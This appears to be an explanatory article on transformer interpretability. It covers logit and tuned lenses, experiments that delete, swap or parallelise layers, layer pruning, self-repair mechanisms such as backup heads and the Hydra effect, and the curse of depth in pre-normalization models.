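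To check the method, they disabled the 50 top-ranked of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B, an open language model. Its score on a retrieval benchmark fell from 0.401 to 0, compared with 0.292 when they disabled the 50 heads chosen by the best attention-based method. Direct contributions can identify an important group of heads, but they are less reliable for ranking individual heads. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by their measured causal effect instead, only two of the top ten stayed in the top ten.

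The induction circuit shows why the two rankings can differ. The head that records the previous token is essential, but it affects the prediction through the induction head's keys, so its direct contribution can be close to zero. Direct attribution favors components whose output needs no further processing, and these are more likely to be in late layers. Gema and colleagues considered whether this bias could explain why most of their top-ranked heads were in late layers. In the two models they checked, the heads with the largest causal effects were also in late layers, so the bias alone doesn't explain the pattern.

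### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Direct logit attribution splits the final sum by component, while the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, cuts it off at a chosen depth. The logit lens applies the final normalization and unembedding to the residual stream after a given layer, which gives the probabilities the model would output if all later layers were deleted. The result after block k includes only the 2ᵏ paths that skip every later block.

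In the example above, the logit lens puts "Paris" ahead by 1.90 at the embedding, "Rome" ahead by 0.45 after attention, and "Rome" ahead by 1.00 at the end. The running totals of the table's difference column are −0.6, 0.4 and 1.0. The first two values differ between the methods because the lens normalizes each partial sum by its own size.

In many models, the logit lens shows predictions that gradually approach the final one, which looks like iterative refinement. But these intermediate predictions are meaningful only if the earlier layers represent information in a format that the unembedding matrix can decode, and nothing in the architecture requires this. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it works better, it systematically gives some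 tokens more probability than the final output does.

The tuned lens corrects for this problem. For each layer, it learns a matrix A and a vector b, and applies the final normalization and unembedding to Ah + b instead of the stream h. Training adjusts A and b to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. The tuned lens therefore replaces the later layers with a single learned linear step.

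The learned step makes the readings more accurate but harder to interpret, because it can pick up any information that correlates with the final answer, whether or not the model uses it. It is also trained to match the final prediction at every depth, so an early match doesn't show that the model has already reached its answer. *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes an alternative lens and reports that this lens predicts the output better than earlier methods and is more faithful to the model's causal structure.

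Researchers now also use the lenses to study what information a model reveals. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether an image contained a certain object, then tried to recover other facts about the image. Tuned-lens readings for just two tokens across all layers retained much of the information in the full residual stream, including details the question was not about. This finding can help assess privacy risks, but it also confirms that a lens can expose information the model does not use in its answer.

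Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, tested gradual convergence without using a lens. They compared the residual stream at each depth with its own final state and with the final states from 1,023 other texts. In all six models, the stream was closer to its own final state than to the average alternative from the first layer on. In five of them, however, hundreds of individual alternatives were closer in ordinary distance than the stream's own final state through much of the network.

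The number of closer alternatives generally fell with depth, as expected under refinement. But when Mudarisov and colleagues compared directions instead of distances, they found that new alternatives kept entering the group while others left. They proved that this cannot happen if the stream moves in a straight line toward its final state. Refinement in these models therefore doesn't follow a straight path to a fixed target, and some layers partly reverse distinctions that earlier layers made.

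## Deleting, swapping and parallelizing transformer layers

Researchers test whether one layer of a trained language model needs another's output by changing the layers and measuring how much performance drops, as Veit and colleagues did with image networks. They have deleted layers from language models, reordered them, run them in parallel and replaced them with copies of other layers. These tests are more direct than decoding the residual stream, which only shows how a prediction develops with depth.

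### What each intervention tests

The earlier example of two blocks, which add twice and three times their input, shows how the interventions differ. The input is again 1.

| Intervention | Output | What the network loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | Nothing |
| Delete the second block | 3 | Everything the second block adds |
| Swap the blocks | 12 | The original order |
| Run both on the original input and add their corrections | 6 | The blocks' access to each other's results |
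| Run both on the original input and average their outputs | 3.5 | That access, and half of each correction |
| Replace the second block with a copy of the first | 9 | The second block's own function |

Deleting a layer tests whether the output depends on what that layer adds, either directly or through later layers. Swapping two layers tests whether their order matters, and reversing or shuffling the middle layers extends this test to many layers. Running layers in parallel tests whether each can work without the others' results. Replacing one layer with another tests whether the two compute the same function.

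Swapping has no effect in the example, even though the path through both blocks supplies half of the output. If x is the input, f₁ and f₂ are the blocks' functions and the corrections are small, swapping changes the output by about

f₂′(x)f₁(x) − f₁′(x)f₂(x)

The first term is the second block's response to the first block, and the second term is the first block's response to the second. Swapping the blocks is harmless whenever the two terms are equal, even if both are large. Running the blocks in parallel and adding their corrections removes the first term, so it tests composition more directly.

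### Deleting and swapping single layers

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that deleting any layer except the first barely raised a language model's perplexity.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024, revised June 2025), Lad, Lee and colleagues deleted each layer in turn and swapped each pair of neighboring layers in four GPT-2 models and four models from the open Pythia family. They ranged from 12 to 48 layers and had at most 6.9 billion parameters. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy, measured by how often the damaged model's first choice of token matched the intact model's. At the lower end, more than a quarter of the predictions changed, which is a larger effect than the perplexity result suggests.

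Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions of every model, spreading probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one wrong token. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but the GPT-2 models' predictions stayed largely the same.

In the middle of the models, swapping two adjacent layers did less damage than deleting a layer. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the operations can run in either order, but say that more experiments are needed. Swapping adjacent layers is also a mild test because each layer moves by only one position.

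### Four proposed stages

Because the ends of the models were much more sensitive than the middle, Lad and colleagues looked for differences in what layers do by depth. They used a similarity measure to group neighboring layers into blocks, and proposed four stages of processing. They examined 16 models in all, adding members of the Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families.

In the first stage, detokenization, the model combines the pieces of a word or name into one representation. Attention heads in early layers attend mostly to the nearest tokens, and this local focus weakens in deeper layers. In Pythia-2.8B, one early head moves information to the last token of long words such as "shenanigans", which the model splits into several tokens. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer extends the embedding, which would explain why a model fails without it.

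The next stage is feature engineering. Lad and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to decide from the residual stream whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. In these middle layers, the logit lens still gave predictions spread over many tokens, so the models seem to represent meaning before they use it to predict. However, even the best probes answered this yes-or-no question correctly only a little over 60% of the time.

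From about the middle of the model onward, the logit-lens predictions become more definite and approach the final output. Lad and colleagues call this third stage prediction ensembling. Over these layers, neurons whose output weights strongly favor particular tokens, which they call prediction neurons, become more common, peaking at about 85% of the model's depth. To test whether these neurons work together, they trained probes on 32 neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that combined several neurons beat single-neuron probes and sometimes the model itself, so the information is spread over several neurons. But the combined probes learned their weights in training, so the result does not show that the model averages independent predictions.

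The last stage, residual sharpening, removes unlikely candidates. Suppression neurons, which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons in the final few layers, where the MLPs' outputs also grow. Lad and colleagues took five neighboring layers and ran each one twice in a row. Repeating layers from the second half of a model made its final predictions more definite, and repeating layers at 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores.

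Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer can take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may progress through the stages differently. The deletion results distinguish only the ends of a model from its middle, so the boundary between the second and third stages depends on the logit lens and neuron counts. The published version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), presents the stages as a hypothesis.

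If the stages are real, all three interpretations of depth apply to the same model. Later stages use what earlier ones built (composition), while the layers within a stage refine features or contribute to a joint prediction. The experiments on image networks suggested a similar division, with composition at the start of a stage and refinement within it.

### Rearranging the middle of a model

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, altered long stretches of layers at once. They left the beginning and end of Llama-2-7B as they were and changed the middle of its 32 layers without retraining. They then scored the model on five benchmarks, with 0 for guessing and 1 for the intact model. From least to most harmful, the changes were:

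1. running the middle layers in parallel, averaging their outputs, and doing this three times in a row
2. running them in random order
3. running them in reverse order
4. running them in parallel once
5. skipping them
6. replacing each one with a copy of the center layer

Models did better with layers in the wrong order than with those layers removed, so the layers still contribute useful information when their input comes from a different part of the model than usual. Random order did less harm than reverse order, as expected if order matters to some extent, because a random order leaves on average half of all pairs of layers in their original order, while a full reversal leaves none.

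The parallel results are harder to interpret because averaging shrinks what the layers add. The average of M layer outputs is

x + (1/M)(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x))

so ten parallel layers add only a tenth of the sum of their corrections. This could explain why running layers in parallel did more harm than reversing them.

The size lost by averaging could also explain why repeating the parallel step helped. In the two-block example, averaging gives 3.5 instead of 12, and repeating the averaged step gives 12.25. Sun and colleagues repeated the step because a layer might contribute only after other layers have prepared its input, and they found that the best number of repetitions was roughly proportional to the number of parallel layers. Restoring the lost size would produce the same pattern. Adding the corrections instead of averaging them would be a cleaner test of whether the layers need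 one another's results.

Replacing the middle layers of Llama-2-7B with copies of one layer quickly reduced the model to guessing, so the middle layers don't all compute the same function. Sun and colleagues also compared the model's internal states after changing only five layers. Skipping the five preserved the usual similarity between states at different depths, but repeating the center layer in their place made the states drift apart. Repetition exaggerates how much the layers differ, though, because the same layer keeps acting on its own output.

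Lad and colleagues' repetition test disrupted the model much less, since it ran each layer only twice and kept all the others. Even so, Sun and colleagues ran layers of Llama-2-7B two or three times and found no improvement over the intact model.

Sun and colleagues found that performance declined similarly in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters as they skipped a larger share of the layers. Mistral-7B behaved like Llama-2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order. This need not conflict with the mild effect of swapping neighboring layers in Pythia models, because shuffling or reversing the middle layers moves them much farther.

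### Mathematics and reasoning

For most of the changes, scores fell fastest on ARC, a set of science exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Running layers in parallel caused a gradual decline on every benchmark except GSM8K. On one GSM8K problem about clothes prices, the parallel version of Llama-2-7B set up the correct multiplications but calculated 3 × 42 as 142 instead of 126.

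Sun and colleagues suggest that some step-by-step reasoning happens within a single pass through the model and so depends on the order of the layers. They contrast this with "semantic" benchmarks such as HellaSwag, which tests common sense by asking for the best ending to a short passage.

The test format may also explain why performance on GSM8K declined quickly. A model has to write out a solution, and one wrong number can spoil the answer, whereas on HellaSwag it only has to choose among given endings. But performance on ARC, which is also multiple choice, declined quickly too, so answer length cannot explain the whole difference.

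### Pruning without repair

Pruning removes parts of a trained model to make it smaller and faster. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, chose layers to remove with a score called block influence:

BI = 1 − average of (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Here x is the vector that enters the layer at a given position, y is the vector that leaves it, and the fraction is their cosine similarity. If x is (4, 3) and the layer adds (−1, 1), then y is (3, 4), the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the score is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. Men and colleagues removed the layers with the lowest scores.

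The score measures how far a layer turns the residual stream, but not how later layers use the change. It also tends to favor early layers. In the untrained pre-normalization networks described earlier, the stream's squared length grows by about one unit per block while each correction stays the same size. If every correction is perpendicular to the stream, the block influence of block ℓ is

1 − √(ℓ/(ℓ + 1))

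which is 0.13 for the third block and 0.016 for the thirtieth. Late layers can thus have low scores merely because the stream is already long when it reaches them.

Men and colleagues found that deleting single layers from the middle or later part of Llama-2-7B did little harm, except for the last layer. Deleting that layer raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its MLP raised perplexity to 12.35, while deleting only its attention raised it to 7.65. They suggest that the final MLP is effectively part of the step that turns the residual stream into token scores.

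They then removed about a quarter of the parameters from four models without retraining. The table gives scores before and after removal on HellaSwag, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and XSum (writing summaries):

| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 71.3 → 53.0 | 45.4 → 44.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 74.8 → 66.6 | 55.0 → 54.7 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 67.6 → 57.0 | 53.9 → 45.8 | 20.8 → 0.04 |
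| Baichuan2-13B | 71.1 → 60.6 | 59.5 → 52.1 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

The pruned models kept 85–92% of their average score over 13 benchmarks. This average understates the damage, because on some benchmarks the intact models already scored no better than guessing. On WSC, which has two possible answers, all four scored exactly 50%. The damage is clearer on individual tasks, where Llama-2-7B answered exam questions almost as well as before but could hardly write a summary.

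### Pruning followed by repair

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Andrey Gromov and colleagues pruned layers from open models and then trained the models further, a step they call healing. Some models could do without up to half of their layers with little drop in performance on question-answering benchmarks such as MMLU.

Mathematics was again more sensitive. When Gromov and colleagues tested Llama-2-70B, any amount of pruning lowered its GSM8K score. Its MMLU score stayed roughly level over a range of pruning, even when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, so generating text is not enough by itself to expose the damage.

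HellaSwag also declined immediately. Gromov and colleagues count it as a reasoning task, whereas Sun and colleagues treat it as a semantic task that depends less on layer order. The two studies agree about GSM8K, but their disagreement over HellaSwag makes it hard to distinguish reasoning tasks from other tasks in general.

Repair also makes the choice of layers matter less. Gromov and colleagues compared choosing layers by similarity with a simple heuristic. The heuristic performed poorly without repair, but after repair the two methods scored about the same. Repair has limits, though. When Sun and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on ARC after skipping some of its layers, the model improved if they had skipped fewer than 30% of them and got worse if they had skipped more.

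*Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) reports that the best layers to remove can depend on whether the model will be repaired afterward. The study evaluates about 53,000 combinations of layers with and without repair, in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models with 28 to 40 layers. For most of the models, it groups the layers into pairs and tests every way of removing up to six pairs. This exhaustive testing avoids a common weakness of pruning studies, where a poor search can miss the best combination.

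The damage from removing a layer, measured before any repair, shows how much the trained model relies on that layer. If the model is repaired before testing, the result instead shows whether the remaining layers can learn to do without it, possibly by taking over some of its work.

### Long chains of reasoning

Recent models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing just one or two layers can severely reduce test-time scaling, the improvement a model gets from using more computation while it answers. Performance collapsed on long reasoning benchmarks but remained stable on knowledge tasks.

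Pruned models may collapse on long tasks because the missing layers perform a step that reasoning requires, or because small errors accumulate. Suppose that pruning adds a 0.5% chance of a fatal error at each step. This would barely affect a one-step question, but a chain of 200 steps would have only a 37% chance of avoiding such an error. A collapse on long tasks therefore doesn't show that the removed layers were specialized for reasoning.

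*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examines whether pruned models lose reasoning ability because of text degeneration, in which their output becomes repetitive or incoherent. Removing layer 2 from a Qwen model made its output more repetitive and sharply reduced its task performance. Removing layer 24 from a Mistral model also made its output much more repetitive, but task performance did not fall because the repetition came after a valid answer. The study concludes that degeneration is an important side effect of pruning but cannot fully explain the loss of reasoning ability.

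### When interchange and replacement disagree

A layer may be easy to delete because another layer does the same thing or because what it does matters little. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) compared two tests of whether layers are equivalent. Interchange swaps the positions of two layers. Replacement copies each layer into the other's place in turn and takes the larger of the two KL divergences from the intact model.

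The difference between replacement and interchange was large in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. Garcia tested 102 pairs of layers that were at most three positions apart. Under interchange, 18 pairs had a divergence below 0.10, but none did under replacement. In Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of the 31 neighboring pairs had a replacement divergence below 0.05, and interchange gave a lower divergence for every pair.

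Garcia then used each score to choose layers for deletion, without repair, and measured the increase in perplexity on about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text:

| Layers chosen by | Qwen3-8B, 1 deleted | Qwen3-8B, 3 deleted | Llama-3.1-8B, 1 deleted | Llama-3.1-8B, 3 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 2.5% | 10.2% | 9.2% | 40.3% |
| Replacement | 11.2% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 39.1% |
| Block influence | 2.5% | 20.3% | 24.1% | 489.5% |
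| Random choice | 6.6% | 17.2% | 20.2% | 40.4% |

In Qwen3-8B, deleting three layers chosen by the replacement score did almost five times as much damage as deleting three chosen by the interchange score, and far more than deleting the random set. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two scores worked equally well. Neither improved on the random set with three deletions, but with five, perplexity rose by about 85% under either score and by 142% with random choice.

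The advantage of interchange in Qwen3-8B also depends partly on how Garcia used the score. The 10.2% increase in perplexity came from choosing layers within a cluster of similar layers in the middle of the model. A second selection spread the deletions across more of the model and raised perplexity by 15.3%, only slightly less than random choice did. Both increases are still much smaller than the 48.1% for replacement.

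Block influence did very badly in Llama-3.1-8B, where it selected layers 2, 3 and 5 for removal. Men and colleagues had used the same score to remove a quarter of the parameters from the earlier Llama 2 models with moderate losses, so a score that works for one model may fail for its successor.

Garcia also checked how well the replacement and interchange scores for pairs of layers in Qwen3-8B predicted the damage from deleting one layer of the pair. The rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.78 for replacement and 0.62 for interchange. Replacement therefore ranked the pairs better overall, even though it led to worse choices of which layers to delete.

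Even if two layers can be swapped without changing the output, deleting the weaker one can still do harm. In the two-block example, swapping the blocks has no effect, but deleting the second reduces the output from 12 to 3. Garcia argues that deleting the weaker layer should do little harm because layers that can be swapped must contribute almost independently of each other, but acknowledges that this argument gives no guarantee and relies on the deletion results to support it.

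The gap between the tests grows during training. In Pythia-1.4B, the replacement divergence exceeded the interchange divergence by an average of 0.03 before training and 0.40 afterward, so the trained layers were much harder to substitute for one another than to reorder. Most pairs of layers had a small gap, but a few with very large gaps raised the average.

Garcia, an independent researcher and the study's only author, compared deletions in only a few models. In Pythia-1.4B, interchange was again the better way to select layers to delete. Deleting three layers selected by interchange raised perplexity by 62%, compared with 172% for three selected by replacement. For Mistral-7B, Garcia reused the layers selected by interchange instead of making a separate selection by replacement. These results show that the two tests can disagree, but not how often.

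### What "redundant" can mean

Each intervention supports a different claim about redundancy. If deleting a layer does little harm, that layer is mostly unnecessary for the text or task tested. If swapping two layers does little harm, their order matters little, but the model may still need both. If one layer can replace another, its function is an adequate substitute for the other's. If training repairs the damage from removing a layer, the remaining layers can learn to compensate.

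Layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium show how much these meanings can differ. They were the most similar pair in Garcia's replacement test, with a divergence of only 0.036, and deleting layer 5 raised perplexity by 5.1%. But averaging the two layers' weights raised it by 677%. The layers perform similar functions with very different weights, so averaging them produces a layer that performs neither function.

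As in the image networks, layers that can be deleted individually can't always be deleted together. Deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 of GPT-2 Medium separately raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%. Deleting all three raised it by 22.3%, more than the 18% expected if the separate increases compounded.

Even within a single kind of test, which layers look redundant depends on how damage is measured. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues on Llama and Qwen models, where changing the objective used to select redundant layers substantially changed which ones were selected. Kim and colleagues regard this as evidence against treating redundancy as a fixed property of a trained model.

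The experiments rule out the simplest form of ensemble averaging, in which the middle layers are interchangeable copies. They also show that most middle layers do not need the exact output of the layer before them. Both findings would fit a model whose layers refine a shared representation in different ways, but they would also fit one with a few essential dependencies among many weak ones. The sharp drops in mathematics performance make the second possibility hard to dismiss.

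## Why a transformer survives the loss of a layer

Deleting a middle layer of a language model usually does little damage, and there are three possible reasons. Other components may already do the same work (duplication), later components may change their output to make up for the loss (compensation), or the layer's update may be small compared with the residual stream. Each explanation makes different predictions about the logit of the correct token:

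| Explanation | Component's own contribution | Later components after removal | Fall in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Can be large | Do not change | The full contribution, but the other copies keep the right token ahead |
| Compensation | Can be large | Change to offset the loss | Less than the contribution |
| Small update | Small | Barely change | Small |

More than one explanation can be true of the same model, since its components may differ.

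### Direct and total effect

Researchers can distinguish duplication from compensation by comparing a component's direct and total effects. The direct effect, which direct logit attribution calculates, is what the component's output adds to a logit while all other outputs stay fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers remove that output and let every later component respond.

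Suppose an attention head contributes 2 logits to the correct token, but removing the head lowers that token's logit by only 0.5. Later changes must have restored the other 1.5. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define this amount as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect = −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5

Several changes could add up to 1.5. Another head might raise its contribution from 0.2 to 1.0, an MLP that used to subtract 0.6 might subtract only 0.1, and the final normalization might supply the remaining 0.2.

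The total effect can also be larger than the direct effect, as with the previous-token head in an induction circuit.

Many of these experiments replace a component's output instead of deleting it. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over similar texts, and resample ablation uses its output on a different text. Both remove the information specific to the current text but give later layers a more typical input than a vector of zeros would.

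### Backup heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found self-repair while studying how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives the correct name, here "Mary", a higher logit than the repeated name, by an average of 3.56 over many such sentences. Three attention heads, the name movers, copy the correct name to the output. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower its logit.

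Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages from similar sentences about unrelated people. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because heads that had contributed little before now compensated for most of the loss. The researchers identified eight of these heads as backup name movers. Four closely resembled the originals, while the others behaved differently, including two that copied both names equally. The negative name movers also suppressed the correct name less, and one of them began to promote it.

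Duplication alone cannot explain this result, because the remaining heads changed their contributions. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks that still work when parts are missing.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. They used a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention or MLP sublayer at a time, using its outputs on 15 other prompts, and measured the direct effect of every sublayer before and after each replacement.

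In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 increased the direct effect of attention in layer 20, while the direct effects of other attention layers barely changed. McGrath and colleagues called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace lost ones. Late MLPs also compensated. They lowered the logit of the most likely token in the intact model, but less so when an attention layer that promoted the token was removed.

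At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This compensation was closely proportional to the loss. At layer 23, a linear fit between the attention layer's direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLPs, whereas attention contributed more after removals in earlier layers.

These figures cover only direct effects on one token. Removing early layers had large total effects even though their direct effects were close to zero, so the 70% does not apply to the intermediate results that early layers supply. McGrath and colleagues note that a later attention layer might also restore some of those results, but say that testing this would require removing several components at once.

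Two different mechanisms can hide a removal. Take the formula y = x + f, where x is the term removed. If f always equals −x, the output is 0 with or without x. If f is 0 while x is present but takes the value of x when x is missing, the output is again the same in both cases. Only the second mechanism is a true backup, because in the first, x never reached the output even in the intact network.

### Rescaling by the final normalization

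Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads to look for self-repair on ordinary text. They tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data and ran similar tests on other Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. Self-repair was common among heads in later layers, including heads with no attention or MLP after them.

Part of the explanation is the final normalization, whose divisor depends on the length of the residual stream. A head that supports the likely token tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The normalization then divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after removal, the logit changes by

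(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 12, the head contributed 0.5, and removing it shrinks the divisor from S to S′, with S/S′ = 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 12 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.27 instead of −0.5. Rescaling alone has restored almost half of the head's contribution. But it multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it cannot put the right token back in first place.

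For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% when they set the head's output to zero. Across many layers and models, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this average as rough because the percentages for individual tokens were so extreme that they capped them between 0 and 100.

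### Anti-erasure neurons and noisy repair

Another part of the repair comes from erasure, in which a later component cancels some of what an earlier one wrote. If a head adds 2 to a logit and a neuron then subtracts 1.5, their net contribution is 0.5. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit loses 2 but recovers 1.5. Rushing and Nanda call this recovery anti-erasure.

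On any given token, a few neurons can account for much of the repair. For one head in Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But different texts involved different neurons. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens tested. Many other neurons made small changes that partly cancelled one another, so adding up only the largest contributions can overstate the repair.

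The amount of repair also varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it was close to zero, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect on a token did not predict the effect of removing the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

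### Switching on or steady opposition

A single removal cannot show whether a later component switches on only when something is missing or always responds in proportion to its input. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested conditions between intact and fully removed. The four models tested, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judged factual statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the difference between the logits for "true" and "false".

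Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from these neurons by a dose, λ. At λ = 1, a neuron has its normal value. At λ = −1, it has the value it takes on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. Within this range, the contribution E of a typical later component was close to a straight line:

E = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the dose, and γ measures the response to the dose. Suppose own is 0 and γ is −1.5. The component subtracts 1.5 in the intact model and nothing when λ is 0, so removing the signal restores 1.5. The component follows the same rule in both cases, though an observer who saw only the removal might think a backup had switched on.

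Of the 81 later components tested, 68 responded reliably to the dose. Of these, 52 were "counterweights" with a negative γ, and 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted to the responses at three doses predicted the responses at two other doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In the GPT-2 name task, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

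This is good evidence against a sudden switch in the cases tested, but Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might also fit. Their main experiment covers one task, and they chose components whose weights favored or suppressed words about truth and falsehood. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%. The methods differ, though. Removing a head's output shortens the residual stream, but reversing a neuron's signal doesn't necessarily do so.

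The dose scale may also explain why self-repair looks noisy. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. Deleting the neuron sets its output to 0, which is a dose of −5, well beyond the −1 that corresponds to a false statement. This would do more than remove the neuron's information, and the dose would vary from text to text.

### Neighboring layers that partly cancel

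Layers also often oppose each other in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighboring layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the average cosine similarity between neighbors was about −0.2, and as low as −0.4 for some pairs. Layers farther apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced one another. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

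Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the later layer responds to the earlier one by changing the size of the earlier layer's contribution. The later layer's opposition changed almost linearly with that size, strengthening when they doubled the contribution and weakening when they reduced it. When they removed the contribution, the next layer tended to add something in the missing direction instead, especially early in the model.

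The correction is selective. In the directions where a layer wrote most strongly, the next layer tended either to cancel the addition almost completely or to increase it by about half. Deleting the earlier layer has little effect in the directions that would have been cancelled. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and the layers after them remove the unsuitable ones, but they did not test this idea.

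The opposition develops during training. In OLMo 7B, an open model, it was absent after 5% of training, had started to appear by 21%, and then grew stronger.

### Why later updates turn the stream less

Compensation matters most for components with a large direct effect. Deleting a layer can also do little harm because its update is small relative to the residual stream. With pre-normalization, nothing rescales the stream itself between layers, so its norm tends to grow, and sublayer outputs do not necessarily grow with it.

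In the simple model used earlier, where unrelated updates each have length 1, the stream is about √L long after L updates. One more update turns the stream by 27 degrees when L is 4, but by 6 degrees when L is 100.

A later layer can regain influence by writing a longer vector. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) estimates that the vector must be about as long as the stream to overwrite the stream's contents. But a longer vector lengthens the stream for every layer after it. If each update were as long as the stream and perpendicular to it, the stream's squared length would double at every layer. Trained models can fall anywhere between steady growth and this doubling, depending on how long their updates are and how well they line up.

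### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that this growth makes many deep layers ineffective. They deleted single layers from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models, all of which use pre-normalization, and found that many deep layers had little effect on MMLU scores. In BERT-Large, an older model with post-normalization, the late layers by contrast mattered most on a question-answering test.

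Those models differ in much more than normalization, so Sun, Song and colleagues also trained two models with 130 million parameters that differed only in that respect. With pre-normalization, deleting almost any layer after the first did little harm. With post-normalization, deleting an early layer also did little harm, but deleting a late one did more. This is the best evidence that normalization helps determine which layers a model can lose.

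Sun, Song and colleagues state that the residual stream's variance grows exponentially with depth, but their proof shows only that the growth is between linear and exponential. Their formula multiplies the variance σ² by about 1 + 1/σ at each layer. If the unspecified constants are 1, the variance grows roughly with the square of the depth.

Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalized input of layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ, so layer 25 receives an input one fifth the usual size. They report that it gives lower training loss than earlier methods in models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters. However, a smaller input tends to produce a smaller output. If outputs shrink in proportion, the 101st update in the simple model above is about 4% as long as the stream, compared with 10% without the scaling. Later layers would gain influence only if training changed the weights.

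Later studies support this explanation more than they support LayerNorm Scaling as a fix. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied the number of layers from 12 to 32 while keeping the other settings fixed. Deeper models had higher variance in the last layer, and their layers were less effective. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that LayerNorm Scaling did not discernibly improve how models used their depth, and that it concentrated computation in earlier layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that results with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-normalization kept improving up to 256.

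### Dependence without much damage

An intact model may use a component even if removing it does little damage. The name movers supplied much of the answer, although the model could manage without them. A small update can also be essential. Suppose the stream is (10, 0), a layer adds (0, 1), and a later neuron uses only the second entry. The addition turns the stream by less than 6 degrees, so the layer's block influence is only 0.005, but the addition is the neuron's only source of information.

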